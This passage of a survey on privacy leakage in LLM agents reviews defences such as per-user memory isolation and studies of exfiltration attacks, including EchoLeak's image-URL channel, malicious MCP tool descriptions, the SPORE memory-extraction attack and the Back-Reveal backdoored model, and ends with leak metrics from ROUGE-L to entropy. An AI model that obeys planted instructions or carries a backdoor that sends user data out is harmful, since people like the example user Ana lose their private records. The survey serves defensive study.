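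The command can interfere with the search because the application computes the embedding from the whole message. Gao and colleagues found that adding the same command to different anchors moved their embeddings closer together. Queries about health and finance, which should have retrieved different records, then retrieved some of the same ones. They tested the long commands needed to take over an agent through a tool, so the effect is probably smaller for a user who types a short request. Some attackers reduce this interference by testing several commands and keeping those that change the embedding least.

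Cui and colleagues tested MEXTRA's wording on newer models, using 560 privacy-related queries from an existing dataset. They placed personal data, such as bank account numbers and addresses, directly in the context window, so the test covers the command but not the search for records. They compared MEXTRA with an attack that first shows the model 20 invented examples of compliance, and with an attack of their own. The table gives the percentage of secrets recovered within five attempts.

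| Model | Invented examples | MEXTRA wording | Cui and colleagues' attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.4 | 53.8 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.1 | 5.0 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9.3 | 1.1 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 16.1 | 11.8 | 62.9 |

The new attack counts as successful if the secret is on a list of at most 20 candidates. The attacker still has to find the right one, which took 5.45 tries on average. This is easy with a password that can be tested and harder with a home address. Even so, the results show that a model's refusal of one known request reveals little about its general resistance. The two older attacks extracted nothing from Claude Opus 4.6, but the new one extracted most of the secrets. GPT-5.4 resisted the invented examples better than GPT-5.4-mini did, but was much more vulnerable to MEXTRA's wording.

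### Isolation by user

Isolation prevents these attacks by changing which records the application searches. It attaches an owner to every record and, when user *u* sends a message *x*, ranks only that user's records:

R(x, u) = { d ∈ D_u : dist(e(x), e(d)) is among the k smallest }

D_u is the part of the store that belongs to user *u*. A stranger who asks about diabetes gets the closest matches from his own records, even if they are poor. The search excludes Ana's note, so Gao and colleagues call extraction by a malicious user "impossible by construction" under isolation.

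Users' memories can be kept apart without separate storage. Mem0 keeps all memories in the same physical storage and separates them with filters for the user, agent, session and application. The user's identifier should come from the login, because if the model supplied it, an attacker could try to get the model to supply another user's.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) extends isolation beyond memory. Its framework keeps a separate context, set of tool results and record of information flows for each user, so that one user's data cannot affect what the agent does for another. Isolation does not restrict how the agent uses Ana's records in her own session, so a malicious tool can still collect them there from the parameters the agent passes to it.

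### Memory that people share on purpose

Some designers want agents to learn from one user and apply the lesson to another, which strict isolation prevents. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) presents a system that shares reusable experience between users and stores personal preferences separately. The paper calls for consent and for safeguards against unintended sharing.

The experience an agent stores can include private information. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that serves a research group. It learns one member's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and writes them to a shared store. When a colleague asks, perhaps innocently, what the group is working on, the agent summarises the store and reveals an unpublished line of research.

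*AIM* (2026) enforces access control in the index that the application searches, so other users cannot retrieve a memory that the system has classified as private. This protection depends on the classification. If the system labels a user's diabetes as general travel knowledge, other users can retrieve it.

*Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a test for such errors. Each simulated user has nine items of identifying information that are always private, plus other facts whose privacy varies by user, following real survey answers. The researchers put these facts in files with neutral names, such as a half-completed loan application, where the agent may find them while doing other work. They then record whether the agent opens a file and whether the fact reaches the user's own memory or another user's.

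Group conversations are also difficult because the same person may speak to the agent both alone and in a group. Suppose Ana adds the travel assistant to a group chat with her friend Ben. A filter by user would let the assistant retrieve her note about insulin and mention it in front of Ben, because the records still belong to Ana and she is present.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes to label each memory with everyone who was present when the agent recorded it. The application may add a memory *m* to a conversation only if

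V ⊆ Aud(m)

where V is the set of people who can see the current conversation and Aud(m) is the original audience. The insulin note has an audience of Ana alone, so the application excludes it from a chat that Ben can see. A hotel that the two of them discussed together has both in its audience, and the assistant can recall it later for either of them. If the application cannot establish who is present, it assumes that everyone is and admits only public information.

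In tests on 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the context. Liu points out that this follows from the rule, so the tests check the programming and do not measure resistance to attack. The rule also blocks some harmless uses. The assistant could not use a fact in Ana and Ben's joint chat even if each of them had told it that fact in private. A summary that combines facts from several audiences has no single audience to check, so Liu's system withholds it from everyone but the agent's owner.

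### Disclosure between agents, with and without an attacker

An agent that negotiates or makes enquiries for Ana needs access to her records and must decide which of them to mention. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents reveal too much in ordinary dialogue, when neither side is trying to steal information.

Each agent had an invented user with an average of 147 personal facts, on subjects such as health, money and housing. One agent, the sender, contacted the other about a task. If the task was to negotiate with a landlord, for example, the other agent played the landlord. Each agent could read only its own user's memories. Pairing each of the ten profiles with the nine others for 49 tasks gave 4,410 combinations.

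Qwen3-8B identified the facts that the dialogue stated in full, and labels from GPT-5 determined which of them were inappropriate for the task. The standard was contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a disclosure violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information. For example, it may be appropriate to share a medical history with a doctor but not with a bank's loan officer. The leakage rate is the share of inappropriate facts that appeared anywhere in the dialogue.

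In six-turn dialogues, the average rate ranged from 0.9 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 4.0 per cent for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model that reasons before it replies. If 100 of a user's facts were inappropriate for a task, these rates would mean about one to four disclosures per dialogue.

Sharma and colleagues ran the test under three conditions. The first gave no guidance on privacy. The second told both agents to consider whether the user would expect the information to reach this recipient. The third stressed completing the task but also told them not to share anything private. For three sender models, they compared dialogues of one and six turns. The table shows the six-turn leakage rate divided by the one-turn rate.

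| Sender | No guidance | Privacy guidance | Task emphasis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 3.14 | 1.48 | 2.15 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.40 | 1.49 | 1.37 |

Only one model showed the threefold rise in leakage emphasised in the paper's summary, from about 1.6 to 4.9 per cent. The larger Qwen model leaked no more in six turns than in one. Within the longer dialogues, leakage was highest in the first or second turn for almost every sender and then declined. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it fell from about 4.6 per cent in the second turn to 1.3 per cent in the sixth.

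The leaked facts also varied between runs. When the researchers compared the opening rounds of short and long dialogues with the same settings, only 10 per cent of the leaked facts overlapped. Someone who talks to the same agent repeatedly could therefore learn much more than they would from a single dialogue.

Privacy guidance lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's leakage rate by 2 percentage points, but changed the rates of the Llama models and the Qwen3-8B variants by 0.2 points or less. Sharma and colleagues report an average reduction of about 61 per cent from a rate of 17.8 per cent without guidance. However, they also report that emphasising the task raised leakage by 39 per cent, or 0.9 points, which implies a starting rate of about 2.3 per cent. Because the 17.8 per cent figure doesn't fit their other results, the direction of the guidance's effect is more reliable than its size.

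The paper's main conclusion is that ability and leakage are "fundamentally coupled", because senders that shared more of the information a task required also tended to share more information they should have withheld. However, the privacy guidance lowered average leakage while barely reducing task performance, which is evidence against a strict link. Qwen3-30B also leaked less than the two 4B models, though it completed slightly less of each task. All seven senders were open models from two families released in 2024 and 2025, so the pattern may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

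Deliberate attacks on agents' memories have produced much higher figures. *Is it my preference?* (2026) tests an attack through social interaction on six recent models, all using the Hindsight memory system. The attack's success rate for privacy leaks ranged from 50 per cent on GPT-5.6-Luna to 74 per cent on Qwen3.8-Max. An earlier attack, which disguises the attacker's text as trusted information so that the agent stores a false memory, achieved 22 to 52 per cent on the same models.

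These percentages are not comparable with those in *Loose Lips*, which count facts instead of successful attacks. The two kinds of disclosure also need different protection. A filter for malicious messages might stop some of the attacks, but it would not help when the landlord's agent asks an ordinary question and Ana's agent volunteers her medical history.

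## How do tools and links carry private context out?

The outsider who wants Ana's records can reach the travel assistant only through its tools, so he needs it to read his instructions and send him her data through them.

### Three conditions for exfiltration

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three capabilities that expose an agent to this kind of theft when it has all of them. Simon Willison is the programmer who coined the term prompt injection. The travel assistant meets all three of his conditions:

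1. Access to private data. It can read Ana's stored memories and her earlier messages.
2. Exposure to untrusted content. It reads hotel websites, and anyone can publish a website.
3. A way to send data out. It can open web addresses.

Designers can easily overlook the third because even a tool that only reads web pages can send data out in the addresses it opens, as in the tax-credit example. The address of an image that a browser loads or of a link that a user clicks can also carry data out. If the assistant had no such route, the model might still obey the outsider's instructions, but Ana's data would stay in her session.

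Willison lists 14 products in which he saw this kind of attack between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors fixed almost all the flaws quickly, usually by blocking the route that carried data out. They can correct the code that displays links or loads images, but nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions.

### EchoLeak

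Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and Teams messages. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs privately reported to Microsoft a flaw in Copilot that they named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account of an attack on Copilot. Only employees could prompt Copilot, but an outsider could email an employee. The researchers' email contained hidden instructions and covered many ordinary office subjects, so Copilot was likely to retrieve it when the employee later asked about one of them. The model then read the email together with internal documents and earlier messages. The hidden instructions made it find the most sensitive information in its context window and write it into the address of an image. The employee's browser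 loaded the image automatically, and the request sent the information to the attacker's server.

Copilot therefore met all three conditions. The attack crossed four boundaries between trusted and untrusted material:

| Boundary | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside email and the model | A classifier that looks for planted instructions | The instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
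| Outside email and internal files | None that kept them apart in the context window | The model read both as one text |
| The model's output and the chat page | A filter that removes external links | It missed a less common way of writing links and images |
| The chat page and the internet | A list of sites from which the browser may load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch other addresses on request |

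Microsoft could repair the gaps in its filters, but the missing separation between the email and the internal files is a more basic problem because it comes from how models read text. Ravia calls it an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He argues that a specific name will help engineers build a specific protection, as happened with one type of memory error in conventional software. Willison, in a June 2025 post with the same title, doubts that the pattern is new or needs a name, since models have never been able to take a token's source into account. The two views are compatible. The weakness is old, but defenders can still usefully look for outside instructions to retrieve internal data.

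The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to follow a link, though the employee did have to ask Copilot a question that would retrieve the email. In Aim's demonstration video, the question was about a subject the email mentioned, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that the email could make Copilot access internal files. Ravia claims more narrowly that the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context window. That includes the chat history and any documents Copilot had retrieved, but not every file the employee had permission to open.

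Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. The flaw had a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it against real targets. Reddy and Gujral also report no evidence of exploitation. The lack of customer complaints would be weak evidence by itself, because the planted instructions also told Copilot not to cite the email, and a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

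### The banking study

EchoLeak was a demonstration, so it does not show how often planted instructions work. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) measured that rate with AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agent security. Its banking section has 11 tools and 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill or updating a rent payment.

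The researchers planted a message in the data the agent read during each task. The message claimed to come from the user and asked the agent to email personal data to an outside address. One version asked for the account balance and home address, and another asked only for the password. The other two asked for the password and one or both of the other details. Each model faced 64 combinations of task and message. The six models came out between 2023 and April 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

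The attack had an average success rate of about 20 per cent on most models and 40 per cent on Llama-4 (17B). The rate depended heavily on what the attacker requested in the message. Requests for only ordinary details succeeded in 93 per cent of tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55 per cent on Llama-4. Requests for only the password always failed, except on Llama-4.

Messages that asked for the password and something else succeeded more often, but Alizadeh and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of the requested data leaked, even if the password did not. They also counted password leaks separately. When the message asked for one other detail, GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the password in 3 of 16 tests and Llama-4 in 2, while the other four models never did. When it asked for two other details, four of the six models revealed the password at least once. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not, but with only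 16 tests per model, its drop from 3 to 0 could easily be chance.

Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that safety training has made models less likely to disclose highly sensitive data. In some replies, the model gave the balance but refused to give the password, which fits this explanation. A wider test with card numbers, passport numbers and similar secrets produced the same result, so the pattern extends beyond the word "password". The researchers did not compare models with and without the training, so their explanation remains a conjecture. If it is correct, the training would do little to protect Ana, because the two weeks when her flat will be empty do not look like a secret, and a model might disclose them as readily as an address.

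The scoring may also overstate how much data reached the attacker. In the wider test, the scoring program recorded a leak if the value appeared in the model's output or in the log of tool calls. The output includes the reply to the user, which the attacker cannot read. The sample answers in the paper are addressed to the user, so some of the recorded leaks may never have left the session.

The researchers wrote 32 more tasks to cover more of what a bank's customers ask for, then tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on all 48. The attack worked best during tasks that involved account information, login details or security alerts, and less well during payments and transfers. The researchers attribute this to injections being more likely to succeed when they resemble the user's own request. In a separate test, an injected message with the correct names of the user and the model succeeded in 16.8 per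 cent of cases, compared with 12.7 per cent for one that named neither.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested four defences on GPT-4o. A tool filter limits the agent to the tools the task requires. A detector scans tool results for planted instructions and stops the agent if it finds any. The repetition defence restates the user's request after every tool call, and delimiters mark tool results as text the model should not obey. The table gives the attack success rate and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, both in per cent.

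| Defence | Attack success, 16 tasks | Completed, 16 tasks | Attack success, 48 tasks | Completed, 48 tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 7.8 | 87.5 | 11.4 | 81.2 |
| Tool filter | 3.1 | 50.0 | 1.0 | 83.3 |
| Detector | 0.0 | 43.8 | 1.5 | 47.9 |
| Repetition | 0.0 | 25.0 | 7.3 | 79.1 |
| Delimiters | 7.0 | 78.8 | 10.3 | 73.1 |

The detector and repetition stopped every attack on the original tasks, though a defence with no failures in 64 tests could still have a true failure rate of about 5 per cent. No defence stopped every attack on the larger set. On the 48 tasks, the tool filter was the best of the four defences. It stopped most attacks without reducing the number of tasks completed, whereas the detector reduced that number by about two-fifths.

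The figures for the repetition defence are hard to reconcile. GPT-4o completed 4 of the original 16 tasks with this defence. Even if it had completed all 32 new ones, its total would have been 75 per cent, below the reported 79.1. Either the results on the original tasks changed between runs or the two averages weight the tasks differently. The apparent recovery is therefore not good evidence that repetition only slightly reduces task completion.

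### Model Context Protocol servers

In the banking study, the tools worked as intended and the attacker controlled only some of the text they returned. An attacker may also control a tool itself. Many applications connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking LLMs to outside programs and data. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server, and a user can connect several servers to the same agent.

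Willison warns that users who combine servers may bring the three conditions together without noticing. One server may supply private data, another untrusted content and a third a way to send data out. A single server can also meet all three conditions. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues that anyone can post, open a user's private code and create a pull request (a proposed change to a project) that exposed that code.

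*How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates an attack that uses a tool's description. An application puts tool descriptions into the context window before the model calls any tools, so a malicious server can influence the model without returning a result. Trail of Bits wrote a description containing a trigger phrase, and when the phrase came up in conversation, the agent sent the entire conversation history to the attacker. Waiting for the phrase makes the attack harder to notice than one that acts immediately.

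*WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) describes an attack on an agent connected to two servers. A trusted server gave the agent access to the user's WhatsApp messages, and an untrusted server used the agent to obtain them. WhatsApp encrypts messages on their way between users, but an agent has to read them in plain text, so encryption doesn't protect them from someone who can direct the agent.

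Memory features can expose old conversations even when no tool is malicious. The security blog Embrace The Red found that ChatGPT refers to a user's past chats using information in its system prompt (Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*). If the user asked for a summary of a web page or PDF, the document's author could plant instructions to send the chat history out. ChatGPT did not need to search for the history, because it was already in the context window. Isolating users from one another would not have prevented this, since the chats belonged to the person in the session.

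### SPORE

Demonstrations establish that a route exists, but not how much of a user's memory an attacker could collect through it. Gao and colleagues measured this in July 2026 for a malicious tool connected to an agent that keeps each user's memory separate. They call their attack SPORE. (Cui and colleagues' paper has the same name but describes a different attack.)

The attack uses the loop in which the agent calls a tool, receives a result and searches its memory again. It has three stages:

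1. The tool's first result contains a command that makes the agent include remembered information in further calls to the tool. This command stays in the context window.
2. Each later result contains only a topic, or anchor. The application searches the user's memory for records close to that topic, and the agent passes them to the tool as parameters.
3. Before the limit on tool calls ends the loop, the tool returns text that will restart the attack in a later exchange.

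Sending the command once solves a problem with earlier attacks, in which the command accompanied every anchor and distorted the search. The tool can then choose anchors that bring back as many different records as possible. In symbols, it tries to maximise

| R(a₁) ∪ R(a₂) ∪ … ∪ R(a_N) |

where R(a) is the set of records that anchor *a* retrieves, ∪ combines the sets without counting a record twice, and the vertical bars mean the number of records in the result. The attacker cannot see the whole memory, so his software works from the embeddings of the records it already has. It either explores the edge of a known group of records or looks for a topic far from every known group. After four searches in a row with nothing new, it changes from one method to the other.

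Gao and colleagues tested SPORE on two memories of 200 records each, one from conversations between patients and doctors and the other from long personal conversations. The main tests used GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, and retrieved three records per search. The researchers counted triggers, which are the times the user's own requests led the agent to call the malicious tool. The table shows the percentage of records extracted.

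| Scenario | Triggers | Medical records | Personal records |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The user needs the tool often | 200 | 80.0 | 57.5 |
| The user needs it once per session, then discusses other things | 20 | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| The user needs it once, then asks routine questions in new sessions | 1 | 76.5 | 69.0 |

The researchers adapted three earlier attacks for use by a tool. The best of them extracted 30.0 per cent of the medical records in the first scenario and 21.5 per cent in the second.

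The first scenario represents unlimited triggers, although the test used 200. In the second scenario, the planted text stays in the context window and can restart the attack when the user asks about another topic in the same session. A single trigger yielded only 14.0 per cent of the medical records.

In the third scenario, the agent saves the planted text in long-term memory, where it can remain indefinitely. The user then asked 200 routine questions, which helps explain the high rate from one trigger. The researchers had written these questions to resemble the planted memory so that the application would retrieve it. When the questions were much less similar, the attack extracted 42.0 per cent.

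SPORE can control the search only if the application uses a tool's result as a search query. If the application searched memory only with the user's words, the tool could not choose which records to retrieve, though it might still receive some in the parameters. Other restrictions on retrieval also help. SCMemory, a memory system that decides whether a search is necessary and summarises what it finds, lowered extraction in the first scenario to 55.0 per cent of the medical records and 26.5 per cent of the personal ones.

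Gao and colleagues also ran SPORE on agents they had set up on two production platforms, Dify and Coze, with Mem0 as the memory. Across the three scenarios, SPORE extracted 34.0 to 53.0 per cent of the records on Dify and 29.5 to 67.5 per cent on Coze. These results are good evidence that developers can build vulnerable agents on real platforms, but they do not show how many agents already in use are vulnerable.

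The attacker also needs a tool that the agent will use and his own account on the same agent. He fills his account's memory with known records and refines his commands until they extract as many as possible. These records can cover a different subject from the victim's, so he does not need to know what the victim has stored. This preparation is feasible with a public assistant such as the travel company's, but much harder with one restricted to a company's employees.

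A user might notice something wrong before the attacker had taken most of the memory. In the first scenario, the agent answered only 61.5 per cent of requests properly, so 200 uses of the tool would have spoiled about 77 answers. The agent answered 80.0 per cent properly in the second scenario with 20 triggers. A real memory may also hold far more than 200 records, in which case the same number of calls would probably recover a smaller share.

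Two defences that rely on language reduced extraction but did not stop it. In the first scenario, an instruction not to transmit private data cut extraction of the medical records from 80.0 to 32.5 per cent, and an LLM that screened tool results cut it to 54.0 per cent. Gao and colleagues recommend that platforms isolate memory by tool as well as by user, so that a weather service could never receive a medical record. They also point out that a tool with its own login can read the user's identity from the access token, which could let the attacker sort the stolen records by person.

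### Back-Reveal

Back-Reveal, an attack described in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026), builds malicious behaviour into the model itself, whereas planted instructions normally have to reach the model as text. The attacker fine-tunes an open model, training it further on new examples, so that it steals data under certain conditions. The attacker then publishes it as a specialist assistant, perhaps for carers or students. A user who downloads the model and connects it to a memory and a search tool has also installed the malicious behaviour.

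The hidden behaviour, or backdoor, starts when a question contains a chosen combination of ordinary words from the specialist field. The model looks up the user's details in memory, encodes them and places them in what appears to be a search request. The request goes to the attacker's server, which looks like a documentation source and returns relevant information, so the user still receives a helpful answer.

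Zhang and Pei tested three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters in three subject areas, using invented user data. The backdoor activated on more than 94 per cent of the questions that contained the trigger words. With triggers of two or more words, it activated on at most 0.3 per cent of 5,000 general questions. The models' scores on MT-Bench, a standard test of conversation, fell by less than 1 per cent. An ordinary quality check would therefore probably not reveal the backdoor.

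The server's answers can also steer the conversation towards details that the attacker still lacks. A plain request for the user's location would look suspicious, so the researchers trained a second model to write factual passages that raise the subject indirectly. They tested these passages against two filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, after a ranking step that discards less relevant results. About 87 per cent of the passages got through with NeMo Guardrails and 81 per cent with LLM Guard, compared with 40 and 27 per cent when the server asked openly. Both filters examined only the text that came back from the search, so they missed the stolen data in the outgoing request.

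Zhang and Pei estimate that an attacker could collect 7.8 of ten personal details in five turns from a user who keeps cooperating. The estimate falls to 2.6 if each turn has only a 50% chance that the user continues and the trigger remains active. They calculated these figures from the separate success rates and did not observe them in conversations with real users. The paper's formula also gives lower results for the fully cooperative user, between about 5.2 and 6.5 details depending on the filter. The evidence that the backdoor activates is much stronger than the evidence for how much it would collect over time.

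Back-Reveal works without Willison's second condition, exposure to untrusted content. An agent that reads only trusted documents can still leak private data, because the model itself has been altered. Defences that help a model distinguish instructions from data would not stop the attack, since no one has to plant an instruction in the context window, but limits on where the agent can send requests would still help. The attack reaches fewer people than a malicious email can, because the attacker has to wait for people to install the altered model, give it access to private data and let it contact outside servers.

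## How is a leak measured, from text overlap to Shannon entropy?

The same reply can count as a leak under one measure but not under another. Some measures compare the reply with the hidden text, while others calculate how much the reply helps an attacker guess the secret.

### Comparing the reply with the hidden text

Exact match is the strictest test, counting a leak only if the reply contains the secret character for character. It suits passwords, keys and the random string that Serpa and colleagues planted, but it can miss a leak of long instructions if the reply changes a single comma.

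ROUGE-L gives partial credit. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If the hidden text has *m* words, the reply has *n* words and the shared series has *L* words, then

recall = L / m

precision = L / n

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

Recall is the share of the hidden text that the attacker recovered, and precision is the share of the reply that matches the hidden text. ROUGE-L combines the two and ranges from 0 to 1. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, count a system prompt as leaked when ROUGE-L reaches 0.80, a threshold they take from earlier work.

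Some researchers report only recall, which can change whether an attempt counts as a leak. If an assistant recites a 30-word system prompt in the middle of a 90-word reply, recall is 1 but ROUGE-L is 0.5, so the attempt fails the 0.80 test even though the attacker has every word of the prompt.

A short invented system prompt for the travel assistant shows how far the measures can diverge:

> You are a travel assistant. Always be polite and brief. Offer up to 15 per cent off if a customer plans to book elsewhere. Use key 7e3c07af93c164dd8b7f0c3e15da70c2 for hotel bookings.

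This prompt has 30 words, counting the key as one. Suppose one attacker gets a copy of everything except the key, and another gets only the key. A third gets this paraphrase: "My job is to help people plan trips in a short, courteous way. Anyone about to go to a competitor can have a discount of as much as 15 per cent." Only five of the paraphrase's 31 words ("a", "to", "15", "per" and "cent") appear in the same order in the prompt.

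| Reply | ROUGE-L | Contains the exact key | Reveals the discount rule |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Copy without the key | 0.98 | No | Yes |
| Paraphrase | 0.16 | No | Yes |
| Key alone | 0.06 | Yes | No |

A study with a threshold of 0.80 would count one leak in three attempts. But the reply with the lowest score would be the most useful to someone who wanted free hotel rooms.

### Embeddings, judges and counts of records

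Embedding similarity would probably rate the paraphrase much higher, but it is less suited to small details that matter. A reply that gave the discount as 50 per cent would have almost the same general meaning as the true rule, and a random key has hardly any meaning to compare.

Embedding similarity scores also have no natural zero, since unrelated texts can have some similarity. Yang and colleagues tested LeakBench, their benchmark of 50 real-world system prompts, using both embeddings and a judge, an LLM that rates how much of the system prompt a reply reveals on a scale from 1 to 10. In one test, they replaced the readable prompt with learned vectors, a defence known as PromptObfuscation. The judge's average scores were 1.14 for Llama-2 (a 2023 model) and 1.12 for Llama-3.1 (2024), which indicates almost no leakage. But the average embedding similarity was 0.33 for Llama-2 and 0.16 for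 Llama-3.1, so a similarity of 0.33 does not mean that a third of the prompt leaked.

The two measures can even rank defences in opposite orders. On Llama-2, Yang and colleagues tested two ways of adding protective text to the system prompt:

| Defence | Judge's score (1 to 10) | Embedding similarity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random Insertion | 5.37 | 0.69 |
| Repeated Prefix | 5.66 | 0.64 |

Lower scores mean less leakage, so Random Insertion is better on the judge's scores and worse on the embedding scores. The gaps are small and may be due to chance, but they are large enough to change which defence ranks first in a table.

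A judge can recognise a paraphrase and follow an instruction to give a leaked key more weight than a leaked greeting. But its score depends on the model and the wording of its instructions, and a score of 6 does not mean twice as much leakage as a score of 3.

Researchers usually measure leaks of stored memories by counting records. The record extraction rate is the number of different records the attacker recovers, divided by the number in the store. It can be far lower than MEXTRA's complete extraction rate, which is the share of prompts that succeed. If 50 prompts to a store of 200 records all return the same four records in full, the complete extraction rate is 100 per cent, but the record extraction rate is 2 per cent. The record extraction rate treats all records alike, so Ana's preference for aisle seats counts as much as the dates when her flat will be empty.

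All these measures look for the secret in the text. Fairoze and colleagues point out that such a judge will report no leak if the model never states, paraphrases or implies the secret, even when the reply contains clues that a trained program could use. An alternative is to test whether someone can guess the secret from the output. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), a model with a secret word in its context window writes a short story, and a guesser then has up to 20 rounds to name the word. In another version, the guesser sees two stories and picks the one whose writer had a given secret, a choice that would be right half the time by chance.

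### Shannon entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

Information theory expresses an attacker's uncertainty in bits. Blackwell, Becker and Clark (2025), in *NIFuzz*, apply it to leaks in conventional software, and the same formulas work for an LLM. Let X be the secret and Y the model's reply. The Shannon entropy of the secret is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the attacker gives to the value *x* before seeing a reply, and Σ adds up the terms for all possible values. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If all *n* values are equally likely, the formula reduces to log₂ *n*.

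Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains after the attacker sees the reply:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(y) Σ p(x|y) log₂ p(x|y)

Here p(x|y) is the probability of the value *x* given the reply *y*. The inner sum measures the uncertainty after one particular reply, and the outer sum averages the results, giving more weight to likelier replies. Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies:

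I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

A secret number from 00 to 99, with all 100 values equally likely, has an entropy of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. A reply that reveals the first digit leaves ten equally likely values, so the conditional entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The mutual information is also 3.32 bits, half the original uncertainty. A reply unrelated to the number would leave all 6.64 bits.

Each of the 32 random characters in the travel company's API key has 16 possible values and contributes 4 bits, for a total of 128. A yes-or-no fact, such as whether Ana has diabetes, has an entropy of at most 1 bit. If the attacker thinks one customer in ten has diabetes, the entropy is 0.47 bits. A count of bits does not measure harm, because the company can replace a leaked key in minutes but Ana cannot make her diagnosis private again.

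The success rate in a guessing test also gives a lower bound on the leak in bits. Suppose a secret has two equally likely values, and a guesser who sees the output picks the right one 80 per cent of the time. The remaining uncertainty is then at most 0.72 bits, so the output revealed at least 0.28 of the original 1 bit.

### The query affects the result

An attacker normally chooses the queries, so the leak can be much larger than the average over all queries. Blackwell and colleagues illustrate this with a small program that takes a public number and a secret number, each between 0 and 255. If the public number is a multiple of 4, the program returns the remainder when the secret is divided by 4. Otherwise it returns a value that depends only on the public number.

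The remainder has four equally likely values, so it reveals 2 bits. Only a quarter of the public numbers produce it, which makes the average 0.5 bits per run. Blackwell and colleagues obtain this average with conditional mutual information, which treats the public number as known:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

An observer who sees the output but not the public input Z learns less, about 0.2 bits on average, because he usually cannot tell whether the output depends on the secret. An attacker who knows how the program works would always enter a multiple of 4 and get 2 bits. Blackwell and colleagues call this maximum the channel capacity. Their real-world example is the Heartbleed bug in the encryption software OpenSSL, where one request could leak from zero to about 64 kilobytes, depending on how the attacker wrote it.

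For an LLM application, Z is the attacker's message. Most customers ask about hotels, so a test of typical messages may find very little leakage even if a particular request reveals the whole system prompt.

An LLM's capacity is harder to measure than the capacity of Blackwell and colleagues' program. Their program always gives the same output for the same inputs, so they can fix the public input and count how many different outputs the possible secrets produce. An LLM can give many replies to one message even when the secret stays the same, so a tester has to compare the probabilities of replies under different secrets.

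### Why the average can mislead

Suppose that a request makes the travel assistant reveal its full 128-bit key half the time and refuse the other half, and that a refusal contains no clue. The conditional entropy is

H(X|Y) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 128 = 64 bits

The attacker's best guess at the key succeeds half the time, even though the key has 64 bits of uncertainty, because he either has the key or knows nothing about it. If the same uncertainty were spread over equally likely values, there would be about 18 billion billion of them, and the key would be much harder to guess.

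Now suppose that the assistant always reveals the first 16 of the key's 32 characters. The other 16 have 64 bits of entropy, so the conditional entropy and the mutual information are again 64 bits each. But the attacker's best guess now succeeds with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 1 in 18 billion billion. Shannon's measures therefore give the same result for a leak that reveals the whole key in half of all attempts and one that leaves the attacker almost no chance of guessing it.

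The average number of guesses has a similar weakness. Massey (1994) proved that if the entropy is at least 2 bits, the best strategy for guessing one value after another needs an average of at least

E[G] ≥ ¼ × 2^H(X) + 1

guesses. For the two-digit secret, the bound is 26 and the true average is 50.5. Massey also showed that no useful upper bound exists, because the average can be enormous even when the entropy is tiny. A few very unlikely values that take a very long time to find are enough to raise it. When the assistant reveals the key half the time, the attacker needs one guess after a disclosure and about 2¹²⁷ after a refusal, which gives an average of about 2¹²⁶. That figure correctly describes the work needed to find the key every time, but an attacker who gives up after one guess still succeeds half the time. (These are guesses at the value, which are different from queries to the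 model.)

### Min-entropy leakage

Min-entropy is based on the attacker's best single guess. *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010), a paper on verifying the security of programs, uses the highest probability of guessing a secret in one try. Before a reply, this is the probability of the likeliest value. After a reply, it is

V(X|Y) = Σ p(y) max p(x|y)

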